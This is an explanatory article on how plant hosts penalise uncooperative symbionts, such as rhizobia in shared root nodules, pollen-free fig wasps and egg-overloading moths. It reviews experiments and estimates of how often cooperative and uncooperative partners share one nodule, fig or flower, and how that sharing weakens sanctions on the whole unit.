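# Mixed infections and the limits of host sanctions: when a host cannot tell which partner did the work

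## What sanctions are and why shared units weaken them

Many plants depend on, and feed, smaller organisms that live in or on them. Biologists call the plant the host and the smaller partner a symbiont. A host sanction is any host response that lowers the reproductive success of symbionts that provide less benefit. The definition does not require intent, so a plant that sends more sugar to its productive tissues than to the rest imposes a sanction, even if that response first evolved for another reason.

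Sanctions are harder to apply when partners share a single structure. Take a pea plant with a nodule, a small swelling on its root, that holds two strains of bacteria. One strain turns nitrogen gas from the air into ammonia, which the plant needs, while the other lives on the same supplies and produces no ammonia. If the plant responds only to the nodule's total ammonia output, it can only feed or starve both strains together. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, found that their peas treated a fixing and a non-fixing strain in one nodule alike.

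### Nodules, figs and root fungi

Legumes, the family that includes peas, beans, soybeans and clover, form root nodules with soil bacteria called rhizobia. The root releases compounds that attract the bacteria, which release signal molecules in response. A root hair then curls around the bacteria, and they move inward through a tube that the plant builds. Root cells meanwhile divide to make the nodule, and the bacteria settle inside those cells. Many become bacteroids, the form that fixes nitrogen, which means turning nitrogen gas into ammonia. The plant supplies carbon compounds from photosynthesis, and the bacteroids supply ammonia. According to Underwood and colleagues, this exchange lasts until the plant has the nitrogen it requires. Then the nodule breaks down, and bacteria that can still live on their own presumably return to the soil.

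Which bacteria in a nodule leave descendants depends on the legume. A soybean nodule stops growing at a certain size, and its bacteroids can usually go back to reproducing. A pea nodule keeps growing, and its bacteroids swell, lose the ability to reproduce and die when the nodule does. Only the undifferentiated bacteria in the same nodule, which have never fixed nitrogen, leave descendants, so the bacteroids' genes reach the next generation only through these relatives. This makes it harder to say which bacteria a sanction has to harm.

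Fig trees have a very different partner, the pollinating fig wasp. *Moving Your Sons to Safety* describes a fig as a hollow ball with hundreds or thousands of tiny female flowers on its inner wall, each of which can produce one seed or one wasp. *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (Greeff and Kjellberg, 2022) describes the wasp's life cycle. A mated female carrying pollen squeezes into the fig through a small opening at its tip, often losing her wings on the way. Now called a foundress, she pollinates flowers and lays eggs, one to a flower. A flower with an egg becomes a gall, which draws nutrients from the tree and feeds a single larva. When the young wasps mature, the males mate with the females and chew an exit hole, and the females collect pollen and leave to find another fig.

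The tree thus gets seeds and wasps that carry its pollen, and gives up some of its flowers to raise wasps. A foundress that arrives without pollen can still lay her eggs. Several foundresses often enter the same fig, so the young of one with pollen and one without may develop side by side. *Making the most of your pollinators* points out that in about half of all fig species, wasps can breed on only one sex of tree. A wasp that enters a fig on a female tree pollinates flowers that produce seeds, but she leaves no offspring however well she pollinates, so her failure to breed is not a sanction.

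Mycorrhizal fungi live in and around plant roots and trade soil minerals for the plant's carbon. Grman (2009) notes in *Plant sanctions cannot prevent parasitism by cheating mycorrhizal fungi* that they can greatly help plants in poor soils but can act as parasites in rich ones.

### Why a host with many partners needs sanctions

Fixing nitrogen takes energy that a bacterium could otherwise spend on its own growth, and rhizobia in a nodule fix far more nitrogen than they use themselves. Each legume picks up its rhizobia afresh from the soil rather than inheriting them from its parent, and it typically picks up several lineages. A single lineage would get the whole return from a healthier plant, and inheritance would tie the bacteria to the plant more closely still. When there are several lineages, a plant with more nitrogen photosynthesises more and can feed all of them better, but only those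 that fixed the nitrogen use energy to do so.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten equally common strains share a plant. A strain that fixes nitrogen loses one unit of growth but makes the plant healthier, which adds five units to the total the bacteria receive. If the plant spreads those five units evenly, the strain gets back only half a unit, so it would grow more by fixing nothing. The same holds for the other nine, although all ten would do better if all of them fixed nitrogen. This is a tragedy of the commons. In *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions*, Denison, Ratcliff and colleagues (2007) concluded that when strains share all the benefits of fixing nitrogen but each bears its own losses, strains that put resources into their own reproduction would displace the more helpful ones.

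Legumes are bad at admitting only good fixers, which would let them avoid the problem. *Competition, Nodule Occupancy, and Persistence of Inoculant Strains* reviews experiments with nearly identical strains, in which a mutant that could not fix nitrogen competed for nodules about as well as its parent. Research therefore turned to what happens after infection. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* distinguishes partner selection, the preferential formation of nodules with certain strains, from sanctions, which act on nodules that already exist.

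An uncooperative partner provides little or no benefit to the host, whether or not it gains anything by this. A cheater is an uncooperative partner that gains reproductive success by withholding the benefit. Many papers use "cheater" for both, but the difference matters because selection favours cheaters and does not necessarily favour other uncooperative partners. A small fraction of wild fig wasps carry no pollen. Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012), in *Precision of host sanctions in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, call these wasps uncooperative because nobody had shown that a wasp benefits from carrying no pollen. The evidence for cheating is better in *Rhizobium etli*, a partner of the common bean. *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating* reports that mutants defective in nitrogen fixation outcompeted the normal strain when the two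 shared a nodule.

Researchers disagree about whether sanctions would be enough to hold cheaters down. *Negotiation, sanctions and context dependency in the legume-rhizobium mutualism* presents a model in which less cooperative strains keep an advantage in the population as a whole even when sanctions work. Cooperation survives in the model with the help of partner fidelity feedback, the return that a strain receives because the plant it helped grows better. This result concerns the whole bacterial population over generations. An experiment can settle the narrower question of whether an individual plant penalises poor fixers at all.

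### The soybean experiment

Toby Kiers, Robert Rousseau, Stuart West and Ford Denison published such an experiment on soybeans in 2003. They took a single strain of bacteria that normally fixes nitrogen and stopped it from doing so by replacing the air around the nodules with 80% argon and 20% oxygen. Only traces of nitrogen gas remained, which by their estimate cut fixation to about 1% of the normal rate. Control nodules got ordinary proportions of nitrogen and oxygen. Because both treatments used the same strain, genetic differences between strains could not explain the result.

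They did this at three scales. In the first test, whole root systems received one gas or the other. Three months after planting, the team crushed the nodules, spread the contents on plates and counted the colonies that grew. But a plant without any nitrogen supply is a poor host for all its bacteria, so the second test divided the roots of each of 12 plants between two chambers, one with argon and one with air, for five weeks. The third test enclosed two single nodules of equal size on the same plant in separate small chambers for ten days, one in argon and one in air, and the team repeated this six times. In the second and third tests, each plant had both working and failing nodules to divide its resources between.

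At every scale, the bacteria that could fix nitrogen reached larger numbers inside the nodules. Preventing the others from fixing nitrogen cut their reproductive success by about half. About twice as many bacteria also escaped into the surrounding sand or water on the fixing side, and those from fixing nodules survived better over five months in sand. Only the root-surface counts in the divided-root test showed no clear difference.

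The bacteria deprived of nitrogen gas were unlikely to have been held back by a shortage of nitrogen for their own growth. Kiers and colleagues calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have let the bacteroids quadruple in the ten days of the single-nodule test. They also found a plausible mechanism for the sanction, which is that the plant restricts the bacteria's oxygen. Within 48 hours the interior of the non-fixing nodules held less oxygen, and the nodules had become less permeable to it. The plant controls that permeability. A cut in the sugar supply would have raised the oxygen level in the nodule, because bacteria with less fuel use less oxygen.

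Kiers, Rousseau and Denison later found, in *Measured sanctions*, that the severity of the penalty in soybean varied with how much nitrogen the bacteria fixed. In *Experimental and modelling approach to the legume-Rhizobium interaction*, however, soybeans received a fixing strain and a non-fixing mutant together, and bacterial survival in the nodules gave no evidence of sanctions. The case for sanctions in legumes no longer rests on soybean alone. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential of infecting rhizobia* treats sanctions as well established and finds that peas compare nodules across the whole root system.

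### What changes when two strains share a nodule

Every nodule in the 2003 experiment held one strain, and the argon at once stopped all the bacteria in a nodule from fixing nitrogen. They would all suffer whether soybeans can shut down individual bacteroids that fail to fix or can only restrict the nodule as a whole. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty exists, but not how precisely the plant can target it within a nodule.

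A unit, also called a module, is any structure that a host can reward or starve separately, such as a nodule, a fig or a flower. A mixed unit holds both cooperative and uncooperative partners. A whole-unit sanction affects every partner in the unit according to the unit's total output, while a within-unit sanction affects only the uncooperative partner. Jandér and colleagues call these "modular" and "individualised" sanctions, and note that the two are equivalent when each unit holds one partner. They found that fig trees penalise whole figs, but there is evidence that some legumes penalise a poor strain inside a shared nodule.

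Under a whole-unit sanction, an uncooperative partner can free ride (some papers say "piggyback"), receiving rewards earned by a cooperative partner in the same unit. The invented numbers from before show how much difference this can make, if the plant returns all five units to the nodule that earned them. A nodule full of nitrogen-fixing (Fix+) bacteria spends one unit and receives five, a net gain of four, while a nodule full of non-fixing (Fix−) bacteria gets nothing. A nodule with half of each produces half as much and receives 2.5 units, of which each strain takes 1.25. The Fix+ half spends half a unit fixing nitrogen, so its net gain is 0.75, while the Fix− half keeps the full 1.25.

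So the same sanction that favours the Fix+ strain when the strains occupy separate nodules puts it at a disadvantage when they share one. This example assumes that the reward rises in proportion to the nodule's output and that the strains split it evenly. If the plant instead shut down every nodule below a certain output, both strains in a shared nodule could get nothing. Sharing would then fail to protect the Fix− strain, and it would also deprive the Fix+ strain of the reward it would have earned alone.

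Before the soybean experiment, Denison (2000) wrote in *Legume Sanctions and the Evolution of Symbiotic Cooperation by Rhizobia* that mixed nodules could make whole-nodule sanctions less effective. He also explained why penalizing individual bacteroids would help only in some legumes. Where bacteroids can reproduce, as in soybean, destroying those that don't fix nitrogen prevents them from leaving descendants and selects for strains that do fix it. Pea bacteroids can't reproduce, so destroying them would not have this effect.

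For legumes like pea, Denison's alternative was a sanction on the whole nodule. When one strain fills the nodule, the undifferentiated bacteria are close kin of the bacteroids, so starving an unproductive nodule still selects against the genes that made it unproductive. When a second strain shares the nodule, there are two sets of undifferentiated bacteria, neither of which fixes nitrogen. *Lotus japonicus alters in planta fitness of Mesorhizobium loti dependent on symbiotic nitrogen fixation* argues that the host cannot tell from their output which set belongs to the better strain.

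In 2007, Denison and colleagues asked why poor fixers are still common if plants penalise them. Shared nodules were one possible explanation. Their soybeans imposed only partial sanctions when fixation was intermediate, as one would expect in a mixed nodule, so a Fix− strain sharing a nodule with a productive strain might be penalised only lightly. How much this matters in a field depends on how often strains share a nodule, which Denison listed as unknown in 2000.

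## Measuring how often cooperative and uncooperative partners share a unit

Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017) report in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* that published estimates of how often two strains share a nodule range from 2% to 74%. Jandér and colleagues give 7–74% for laboratory studies alone. Some of this spread reflects real differences between plants, strains and growing conditions. The rest comes from the methods. Most miss some mixed nodules, and at least one also counts some unmixed nodules as mixed.

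### Finding two strains in one nodule

One of the older methods relies on antibiotic resistance. Researchers choose strains that resist different antibiotics, crush a nodule and spread its contents on plates that contain one antibiotic or the other. If colonies grow on both kinds of plate, the nodule held both strains. The method needs no special equipment or genetic modification, but *Competition, Nodule Occupancy, and Persistence of Inoculant Strains* warns that it often misses mixed nodules. It detects only bacteria that can grow on a plate, so it can miss a scarce or dying strain. In peas it also misses the bacteroids, which can no longer divide.

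A DNA fingerprint is the pattern of fragments that appears when a laboratory copies selected stretches of a strain's genome. Fingerprinting works on unlabelled wild strains, so it is useful in the field. But a researcher who fingerprints one colony per nodule will find only one strain per nodule, even if the nodule contains several. Denison and colleagues therefore fingerprinted several isolates (colonies that each grew from a single cell) from every nodule, and found that mixed nodules were common in annual lupines in the field.

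Even several isolates can be too few to detect both strains. If the rarer strain makes up a tenth of the cells that will grow, five isolates will all belong to the more common strain 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With ten isolates, the chance of missing the rarer strain is still 35%.

Testing the DNA of the whole crushed nodule avoids this problem. *Mixed Nodule Infection in Sinorhizobium meliloti–Medicago sativa Symbiosis* combined plating with strain-specific DNA tests, using 60 alfalfa nodules for each pair of strains. Mixed nodules formed with every pair, and also when the researchers added the bacteria to garden soil. Bacterial counts ranged from about ten to a million cells per nodule. With a test this sensitive, researchers have to decide which nodules to classify as mixed, because ten cells of a second strain will hardly change what the nodule produces.

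Double staining uses colour to show both strains in place. One strain carries the marker gene *gusA* and the other carries *celB*. After a series of chemical baths, the *gusA* strain is magenta and the *celB* strain is blue. Westhoek and colleagues used this method on peas and counted the two-coloured nodules under a microscope. The method can distinguish only two labelled strains, and it leaves no living bacteria to culture.

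The stained area is a poor guide to how much of a nodule each strain occupies. The fixing strain seemed to fill 31% of a mixed nodule when it carried the *gusA* label and 75% when it carried *celB*. But swapping the labels did not detectably change the number of mixed nodules, so Westhoek and colleagues' counts are more trustworthy than their area measurements.

Fluorescent proteins do a similar job without killing the bacteria. Microscope work usually limits such studies to a few nodules per plant, but Wendlandt, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Managing Friends and Foes*, photographed whole pea root systems and used software to measure 14,259 nodules. About 15% of the nodules showed both red and green, with a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points. This percentage was the same whether the red and green bacteria were a Fix+ and a Fix− strain or a single strain in two colours.

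Wendlandt and colleagues checked the colours by growing bacteria from some of the nodules. The 26 two-colour nodules gave both red and green colonies, and the 33 single-colour nodules gave only one colour. The software could also record a red nodule and a green one that touched in the photograph as a single large two-colour nodule. The team suspected this because two-colour nodules measured larger than the others even on plants where the bacteria differed only in colour. Growing bacteria from nodules already picked off the root does not show how often the software made this mistake, so the true figure may be somewhat below 15%.

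Two colours can reveal at most two strains. To follow more, researchers give each strain its own short synthetic DNA sequence, or barcode, and sequence the barcodes in individual nodules. *Competition, Nodule Occupancy, and Persistence of Inoculant Strains* describes a study that found up to six strains in one nodule this way. Pooling many nodules before sequencing is easier, but the results no longer show which strains shared a nodule.

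### Why the estimates differ so much

Westhoek and colleagues' own result sits at the bottom of the published range. They gave each pot of peas 10,000 bacterial cells, in Fix+ to Fix− ratios of 1:10, 1:1 or 10:1, and on average 2.02% of nodules were mixed. To explain why other studies found more, they proposed a simple diffusion model:

F = pqε

Here F is the frequency of mixed nodules, p and q are the shares of the Fix+ and Fix− strains in the soil, and ε is the unknown probability that two bacteria enter the same nodule at once. The model assumes that the strains are well mixed in the soil and predicts the most mixed nodules when they are equally common. In a 1:1 mixture pq is 0.25, while in a 10:1 mixture it is about 0.083, so the 1:1 mixture should produce about three times as many mixed nodules. In the experiment, the odds of a mixed nodule were 3.5 times as high in the 1:1 mixture as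 in the 10:1 mixture (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.9).

This supports the model's account of strain ratios, but someone still has to measure ε in each new setting. If strains grow in patches, a root will mostly encounter one strain at a time, and mixed nodules will be rarer than expected from the overall values of p and q.

The model also predicts more sharing when bacteria are denser. Westhoek and colleagues tested this with 1:1 mixtures of 100 to 100 million cells per pot, and each tenfold increase added almost two percentage points to the frequency of mixed nodules. A laboratory inoculum can be far denser than the population around a root in soil, and the experiment will then overestimate sharing in the field.

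Density accounts for only part of the disagreement between the pea studies. Wendlandt and colleagues applied about nine million cells at the base of each plant, some 900 times the dose behind the 2.02% figure. On Westhoek and colleagues' slope, that difference would raise the frequency of mixed nodules by five or six percentage points, less than half of the gap. Underwood and colleagues gave their peas about 2.5 million cells and still found mixed nodules relatively scarce. They picked every mixed nodule they could identify on seven plants and had 21 to analyse. Yet they also cite work that puts the frequency above 20%.

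Water probably affects mixing too. Westhoek and colleagues expect more of it in wet conditions, where rhizobia can spread more easily. According to *Competition, Nodule Occupancy, and Persistence of Inoculant Strains*, rhizobia move little in soil of ordinary moisture, and swimming may help them only briefly, when rain or watering fills the pores. Much of the evidence that swimming helps them form nodules comes from experiments in liquid or flooded material.

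The frequency of mixed nodules also depends on the plant and the bacteria. *Genetic variation and genetic complexity of nodule occupancy in soybean* describes 35 soybean lines given the same mix of two strains. In 27 lines, some nodules held one strain, some held the other and some held both. In one line, a single strain occupied every nodule. Bellabarba et al. (2021), in *Competitiveness for Nodule Colonization in Sinorhizobium meliloti*, varied the bacteria instead and found more mixed nodules when the competing strain was AK83 or BL225C than when it was Rm1021.

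Field evidence is scarcer and conflicting. *Legume-nodulating rhizobia are widespread in soils and plants*, a survey of the Hawaiian island of O‘ahu, contrasts with the lupine result. Most of the plants in the survey had several strains of rhizobia, but it found only two nodules that held two strains each. These studies don't provide a general field rate, so anyone who needs a figure for a particular crop has to measure it in that crop and its soil.

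### Correcting for sharing that the colours hide

Colour counts miss every mixed nodule in which both founders carry the same colour. A founder is a bacterium whose descendants occupy a nodule. Suppose that red and green founders are equally common and enter nodules independently. A nodule with two founders is then equally likely to be red-red, red-green, green-red or green-green, so only half of these nodules show two colours. If 15% of all nodules show two colours, about 30% had two founders.

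More generally, if d is the share of nodules with two founders, the share that looks mixed is 2pqd. This is the diffusion model with ε = 2d. Applying the same correction to Westhoek and colleagues' 2.02%, averaged over their three strain ratios, gives an estimate of roughly 7% for the share of nodules with two founders. After the correction, the two pea studies differ by a factor of about four, down from more than seven.

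The 30% figure is based on at most two founders per nodule. If every shared nodule had three, the chance that all were the same colour would fall to one quarter. Three quarters of shared nodules would then show both colours, so 15% two-colour nodules would mean that only 20% were shared. The correction also doubles the count of any touching nodules that the software mistook for mixed ones.

### Counting foundresses in figs

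Foundresses often die inside the fig they entered. Greeff and Kjellberg point out that researchers can therefore open a naturally populated fig and count the bodies. Jandér and colleagues searched for bodies to make sure the wasps for their experiments came from figs with a single foundress.

Counting foundress bodies fails when wasps leave the figs they enter. *Making the most of your pollinators* examined *Ficus deltoidea*, a fig with separate male and female trees, on a Malaysian oil palm plantation. Almost half of the figs with developing seeds or galls contained no foundress, although at least one must have entered. The researchers also released single wasps into bags that each enclosed several figs. Of the 68 wasps that entered a fig, 50 entered more than one, and some entered as many as six. A body count in this species therefore gives only the minimum number of visitors. The error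 may be smaller in species whose figs produce both seeds and wasps, because foundresses seem less likely to leave them.

Counting foundresses' bodies also doesn't show how many of the young belong to each mother. Jandér and colleagues needed DNA tests for that. A count from one place may not hold for another. *Local ecological factors, not interference competition, drive the foundress number* followed *Ficus septica* in southern Taiwan for two years, after some crops of figs were found to hold far more foundresses than is usual in other fig species. The study attributes the numbers to local conditions, not to wasps keeping one another out.

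### Counting from the uncooperative partner's side

Most of the figures so far are shares of nodules. Judging a whole-unit sanction requires the share of uncooperative partners that have a cooperative partner in the same unit, because these might escape the penalty. The two figures differ greatly when the uncooperative strain is rare.

If 30% of 10,000 nodules have two founders and the rest have one, 7,000 founders are alone and 6,000 are in pairs. If 1% of these 13,000 founders are uncooperative and they enter nodules at random, 70 of the 130 uncooperative founders will be alone and 60 will be in pairs. Since 99% of founders are cooperative, an expected 59.4 of those 60 will share a nodule with a cooperative founder. Only about 0.6% of nodules are therefore mixed, but they contain about 46% of the uncooperative founders.

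This gap has two causes. First, paired nodules have two founders each, so the 30% of nodules that are paired hold 46% of the founders. Second, when a rare uncooperative strain shares a nodule, the other founder is almost always from a cooperative strain. The next table keeps the share of two-founder nodules at 30% and changes only how common the uncooperative strain is.

| Uncooperative share of founders | Share of nodules that are mixed | Share of uncooperative founders beside a cooperative one |
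|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 23% |
| 10% | 5.4% | 42% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 46% |

As the uncooperative strain becomes rarer, mixed nodules almost disappear, but the strain's chance of having a cooperative neighbour doubles. An experiment with equal numbers of both strains therefore understates how often a newly arisen mutant would have a cooperative neighbour. A field survey can miss this sharing entirely. If 0.6% of nodules are mixed, a sample of 100 would contain no mixed nodules about 55% of the time, even though nearly half of the uncooperative founders were sharing. It is more informative to estimate how many nodules have two founders of any kind, and then calculate the rare strain's chance of a cooperative neighbour from that.

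Counting partners instead of units has the same effect in figs. Jandér and colleagues report that 41% of *Ficus nymphaeifolia* figs have a single foundress, but only 24% of wasps are alone in their fig. In 100 figs, the 41 solitary wasps would be 24% of about 171 wasps, and the other 130 would share 59 figs, a little over two to each.

In the related *F. popenoei*, only 7% of wasps are alone in a fig. Wasps without pollen make up 0.3% of the wild population in *F. nymphaeifolia* and 5% in *F. popenoei*, so their companions will usually carry pollen. If pollen-free wasps enter figs as other wasps do, about three quarters of them in *F. nymphaeifolia*, and roughly nine in ten in *F. popenoei*, share a fig with at least one wasp that carries pollen.

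## Testing whom the penalty reaches in figs and flowers

In *Ficus nymphaeifolia*, a wasp without pollen usually shares her fig with one that carries some. She can free ride on this neighbour if the tree penalises whole figs, but she gains little if the tree supplies each flower according to whether it received pollen.

An experiment with one wasp per fig cannot show whether the penalty falls only on the wasp that brought no pollen or on every wasp in the fig, because a lone wasp without pollen leaves fewer young in either case. Jandér and colleagues therefore put two wasps in each fig and worked out which mother had produced which young. The same design would work for other hosts if researchers could stop one partner from contributing and later tell the partners' offspring apart.

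### Two wasps in one fig

The team worked near the Panama Canal. They chose *F. nymphaeifolia* partly because its sanctions are strong. A lone pollen-free wasp has far fewer young than a lone pollinator. Weak sanctions would have made it hard to detect a difference between two wasps in the same fig.

To make pollen-free wasps, the researchers opened figs just before the females left their galls, cut each fig into quarters and removed the male flowers with fine forceps. The females then emerged with no pollen to collect. Wasps from untouched figs collected pollen as usual and served as the carriers. Earlier work had shown that the procedure does not reduce the number of eggs a wasp carries or lays. Like the argon in the soybean experiment, the treatment changed what the partner contributed without introducing a different strain or species.

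The team randomly assigned each experimental fig two pollen-carrying wasps, two pollen-free wasps, or one of each. The second wasp went in five to ten minutes after the first. In the mixed pairs, the pollen-carrying wasp entered first in half the figs and second in the other half. Mesh bags kept other wasps away.

A fig with two pollen-free wasps should contain no seeds, so the team checked the treatment by looking for seeds and discarded three such figs that had more than a few. They also opened every ripe fig and kept only those with two foundress bodies inside.

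To find out which foundress had produced which offspring, the researchers tested the DNA of about 20 daughters and 20 sons from each mixed fig. All the wasps in a batch were sisters from a fig with a single foundress, so the team could identify a family's genetic markers from the sisters they had kept back. Mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to offspring, differed between the two foundresses in 19 of the 28 mixed figs, so it was enough to sort the daughters in those figs. For the sons, and for the daughters in the other nine figs, the team used microsatellites, which are short repeated stretches of DNA whose length varies between families. Only two males could not be assigned to a foundress.

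The tested sample then gave an estimate for the whole fig:

N = r_F × F + r_M × M

The number of young that belong to the pollen-free mother is N = r_F × F + r_M × M, where F and M are the numbers of females and males in the fig, and r_F and r_M are her shares of the tested females and males. Suppose a fig holds 174 females and 26 males, and 11 of 20 tested females and 8 of 20 tested males are hers. She then has 0.55 × 174 + 0.4 × 26, or about 106 of the 200 young. Separating the sexes matters because daughters greatly outnumber sons.

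### What each kind of sanction predicts

Fig trees abort some unpollinated figs, which kills all the young inside, so abortion is clearly a whole-unit sanction even without a parentage test. It was uncertain which young the penalty reaches in unpollinated figs that ripen, where fewer survive. This lower survival accounts for about half of the total penalty in the Panamanian species the team had studied, and for over 90% in eight Old World species.

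Jandér and colleagues set out four hypotheses about this loss. The table gives the number of young that each one predicts for a mother.

| Hypothesis | Pollen-free wasp compared with the carrier in the same fig | Pollen-free wasp beside a carrier, compared with beside another pollen-free wasp | Carrier beside a pollen-free wasp, compared with beside another carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fig, and one carrier is enough | Equal | More | Equal |
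| Whole fig, and resources rise with pollination | Equal | More | Fewer |
| Flower, with some benefit to nearby flowers | Fewer | More | Fewer |
| Flower only | Fewer | Equal | Equal |

The comparison within the mixed fig distinguishes the two whole-fig hypotheses from the two flower hypotheses. It cannot show whether one carrier is enough, so the experiment also needed figs with two carriers. For figs with two wasps of the same kind, the team did no parentage tests and assigned half the young to each mother.

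### Pollen-free wasps did as well as their neighbours

Pollen-free wasps produced about half of the daughters and half of the sons on the larger of the two experimental trees, which supplied 23 mixed figs. On the smaller tree, which supplied five, they produced more than half of the daughters, though chance could explain the excess. The pollen-free wasps' daughters were the same size as the carriers' daughters, and their sons were about 1% smaller than the carriers' sons, a difference that chance could also explain.

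On both trees, a pollen-free wasp also had significantly more young beside a carrier than beside another pollen-free wasp. These results fit a whole-unit sanction and show free riding directly, because the wasp that brought no pollen received the same return as the one that did.

Pollen could have reached the pollen-free wasp's flowers anyway, either because pollen tubes sometimes grow sideways into neighbouring flowers or because she chose flowers that the carrier had already pollinated. In both cases, her young could survive under a flower-level sanction. Jandér and colleagues thought this unlikely because she would then have had fewer suitable flowers and so produced less than half of the young. Their inference is reasonable, but they did not check which flowers had received pollen.

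The two trees gave different results on whether one carrier is enough. On the larger tree, carriers had about as many young when they shared a fig with a pollen-free wasp as when they shared it with another carrier. On the smaller tree, they had significantly fewer with a pollen-free wasp, as one would expect if resources rise with pollination. But two of the smaller tree's five mixed figs pulled down the carriers' average, with 95% and 100% of the tested daughters belonging to the pollen-free mother. The same wasp families produced less lopsided broods elsewhere on the tree.

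The result from the larger tree is also inconclusive. A second carrier did not clearly increase the number of seeds there, so even a tree that matched resources to pollination would not be expected to send much more. Jandér and colleagues suggest that one pollinator may not remove the penalty completely, and that a second adds only a little.

Later measurements help explain why the whole fig is affected. In *Host sanctions in Panamanian Ficus are likely based on selective resource allocation*, Jandér and Herre (2016) compared pollinated and unpollinated figs from these and related experiments. On most trees, the wasps had started as many galls in unpollinated figs as in pollinated ones, but more of the larvae in unpollinated figs died partway through development. On one *F. nymphaeifolia* tree, the walls of unpollinated figs also weighed 29% less than those of pollinated figs.

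This pattern rules out the idea that unpollinated flowers simply fail to form galls. It is consistent with the tree sending less to the fig as a whole, although a fig full of seeds may need a heavier wall anyway. A toxin that kills wasp larvae could also explain the data, but Jandér and Herre considered that explanation less simple.

Jandér and colleagues expect closely related figs to impose whole-fig sanctions too, because all the Panamanian species they compared abort some unpollinated figs and raise fewer wasps in the rest. This expectation extrapolates from one species and applies only to figs whose wasps collect and deposit pollen deliberately. Researchers have so far found neither kind of penalty in figs whose wasps just pick up pollen on their bodies.

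### Smaller young are part of the penalty

Counting offspring understates what a pollen-free wasp loses when she is the only foundress in a fig, because her surviving daughters may be too small to succeed. Jandér, Dafoe and Herre (2016), in *Fitness reduction for uncooperative fig wasps through reduced offspring size*, weighed the daughters of single foundresses in five fig species. In three species, daughters from unpollinated figs weighed only 50–80% as much as those from pollinated figs. The difference was about 10% in the fourth species and too small to confirm in the fifth, *F. popenoei*.

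To find out what this costs, the researchers measured the heads of more than 9,000 wild wasps, some newly emerged and others foundresses that had managed to reach another fig. They then applied Bayes' theorem:

P(foundress | head length) = P(head length | foundress) × P(foundress) / P(head length)

In *F. nymphaeifolia*, about 1.2% of emerging females become foundresses. If a certain head length is half as common among foundresses as among emerging wasps, a wasp with that head length has half the usual chance, or 0.6%. By this method, daughters from unpollinated figs had on average a fifth of the normal chance of becoming foundresses in *F. nymphaeifolia* and 94% of the normal chance in *F. popenoei*.

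A free rider also escapes this loss. In mixed figs, the pollen-free wasp's daughters were as large as the carrier's, and on the larger tree they were clearly larger than daughters from figs with no pollen. Adding a second carrier did not make the young any bigger. These measurements came from the same two-wasp experiment, so they show another effect of the sanction but add no evidence from new trees.

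### When none of the foundresses brings pollen

The penalty can depend on how many wasps share a fig, even when none of them carries pollen. In *Discriminative host sanctions in a fig-wasp mutualism*, Wang, Dunn and Sun (2014) put one, three, five, seven or nine wasps into figs of *Ficus racemosa*. Within a fig, either all the wasps carried pollen or none did. The trees aborted about 60% of the figs that received a single pollen-free wasp. The rate fell as the number of pollen-free wasps rose, and the trees aborted none of the figs with seven or more.

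Jandér and colleagues saw something similar in Panama. Of 25 figs that correctly received two pollen-free wasps and escaped caterpillar damage, only one aborted. In earlier experiments on the same trees, up to 60% of figs with a single pollen-free wasp had aborted. The researchers suspected that the presence of wasp larvae helps prevent abortion.

Although crowds of pollen-free wasps were protected from abortion, Wang and colleagues found that each foundress left fewer young as numbers rose. This also happened in pollinated figs, presumably because more mothers competed for the same flowers, but the decline was steeper without pollen. The total penalty, counting both abortion and lost young, grew with the number of pollen-free wasps. The extra deaths were among daughters, so even a sanction on a whole fig need not affect all the young inside it equally.

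Because these figs held only one kind of wasp, they cannot show whether a tree distinguishes between two kinds. In a second experiment that came closer to testing this, the team introduced one pollen-free wasp and, 24 hours later, seven carriers whose egg-laying organs they had removed. All the young therefore belonged to the pollen-free wasp, while the pollen came from the others. Her success fell between that of a lone pollen-free wasp and that of a lone carrier.

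Pollen from other wasps helped the free rider, but a day's delay reduced the benefit. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty begins soon after the eggs are laid. The two wasps in the Panamanian figs entered within minutes of each other, so a free rider whose neighbour arrives a day later may do worse than the equal shares there suggest. The delayed-pollen result does not show a whole-fig sanction, because the seven pollen carriers may have pollinated the flowers that held the free rider's eggs.

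### Flowers that drop with every egg inside

Yuccas and *Glochidion* trees depend on moths that pollinate their flowers and lay eggs in them, and the larvae eat some of the developing seeds. The moths do harm mainly by laying too many eggs, which can leave the plant with few seeds or none. Both plants make far more flowers than they can turn into fruit, and they drop the rest.

Olle Pellmyr and Chad Huth showed in 1994 that yuccas tend to drop the flowers in which the moth *Tegeticula yuccasella* has laid many eggs (recounted in Segraves 2003, *Understanding stability in mutualisms*). All the eggs and larvae in a dropped flower die. Suppose that one moth lays a single egg and later visitors add several more. If the yucca drops the flower, the first moth loses her egg too, although that egg alone would not have overloaded the flower.

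Both hosts sanction a whole unit, the fig or the flower, but sharing that unit has opposite effects in the two cases. A pollen-free wasp gains from a cooperative neighbour because the neighbour's pollen supports the whole fig, whereas a moth that lays few eggs loses from a neighbour that lays too many because the plant may sanction the whole flower.

In *Selective flower abortion maintains moth cooperation in a newly discovered pollination mutualism*, Goto, Okamoto and colleagues (2010) measured the moths' losses on *Glochidion acuminatum* on the Japanese island of Amami-Ohshima. They collected 50 dropped and 50 retained flowers from each of five trees and counted the eggs. If the trees had dropped flowers at random, about half the flowers with any given number of eggs would have been dropped ones. Instead, dropped flowers made up 68% of those with two eggs and 12 of the 14 with three. The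 trees had kept 27 of the 34 pollinated flowers without eggs.

From these counts and the overall rate of fruiting, Goto and colleagues estimated that a pollinated flower had a 5.9% chance of being retained if it held one egg and a 2.3% chance if it held more. An egg added to an occupied flower is therefore about 60% less likely to be in a retained flower than if the moth had laid it in an empty one, and the chance for the egg already there falls by the same proportion.

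The sanction can still discourage the second moth, since she could have gone elsewhere. Goto and colleagues treat her as the uncooperative partner. One visit delivers enough pollen to fertilise all six ovules, the structures that become seeds, so a second moth adds a larva to feed and no measurable benefit. The tree benefits from dropping flowers that a second moth has visited, because about 61% of seeds went uneaten in fruits with one egg, but only 23% in fruits with two. Selective dropping raised seed production by an estimated 16% compared with random dropping.

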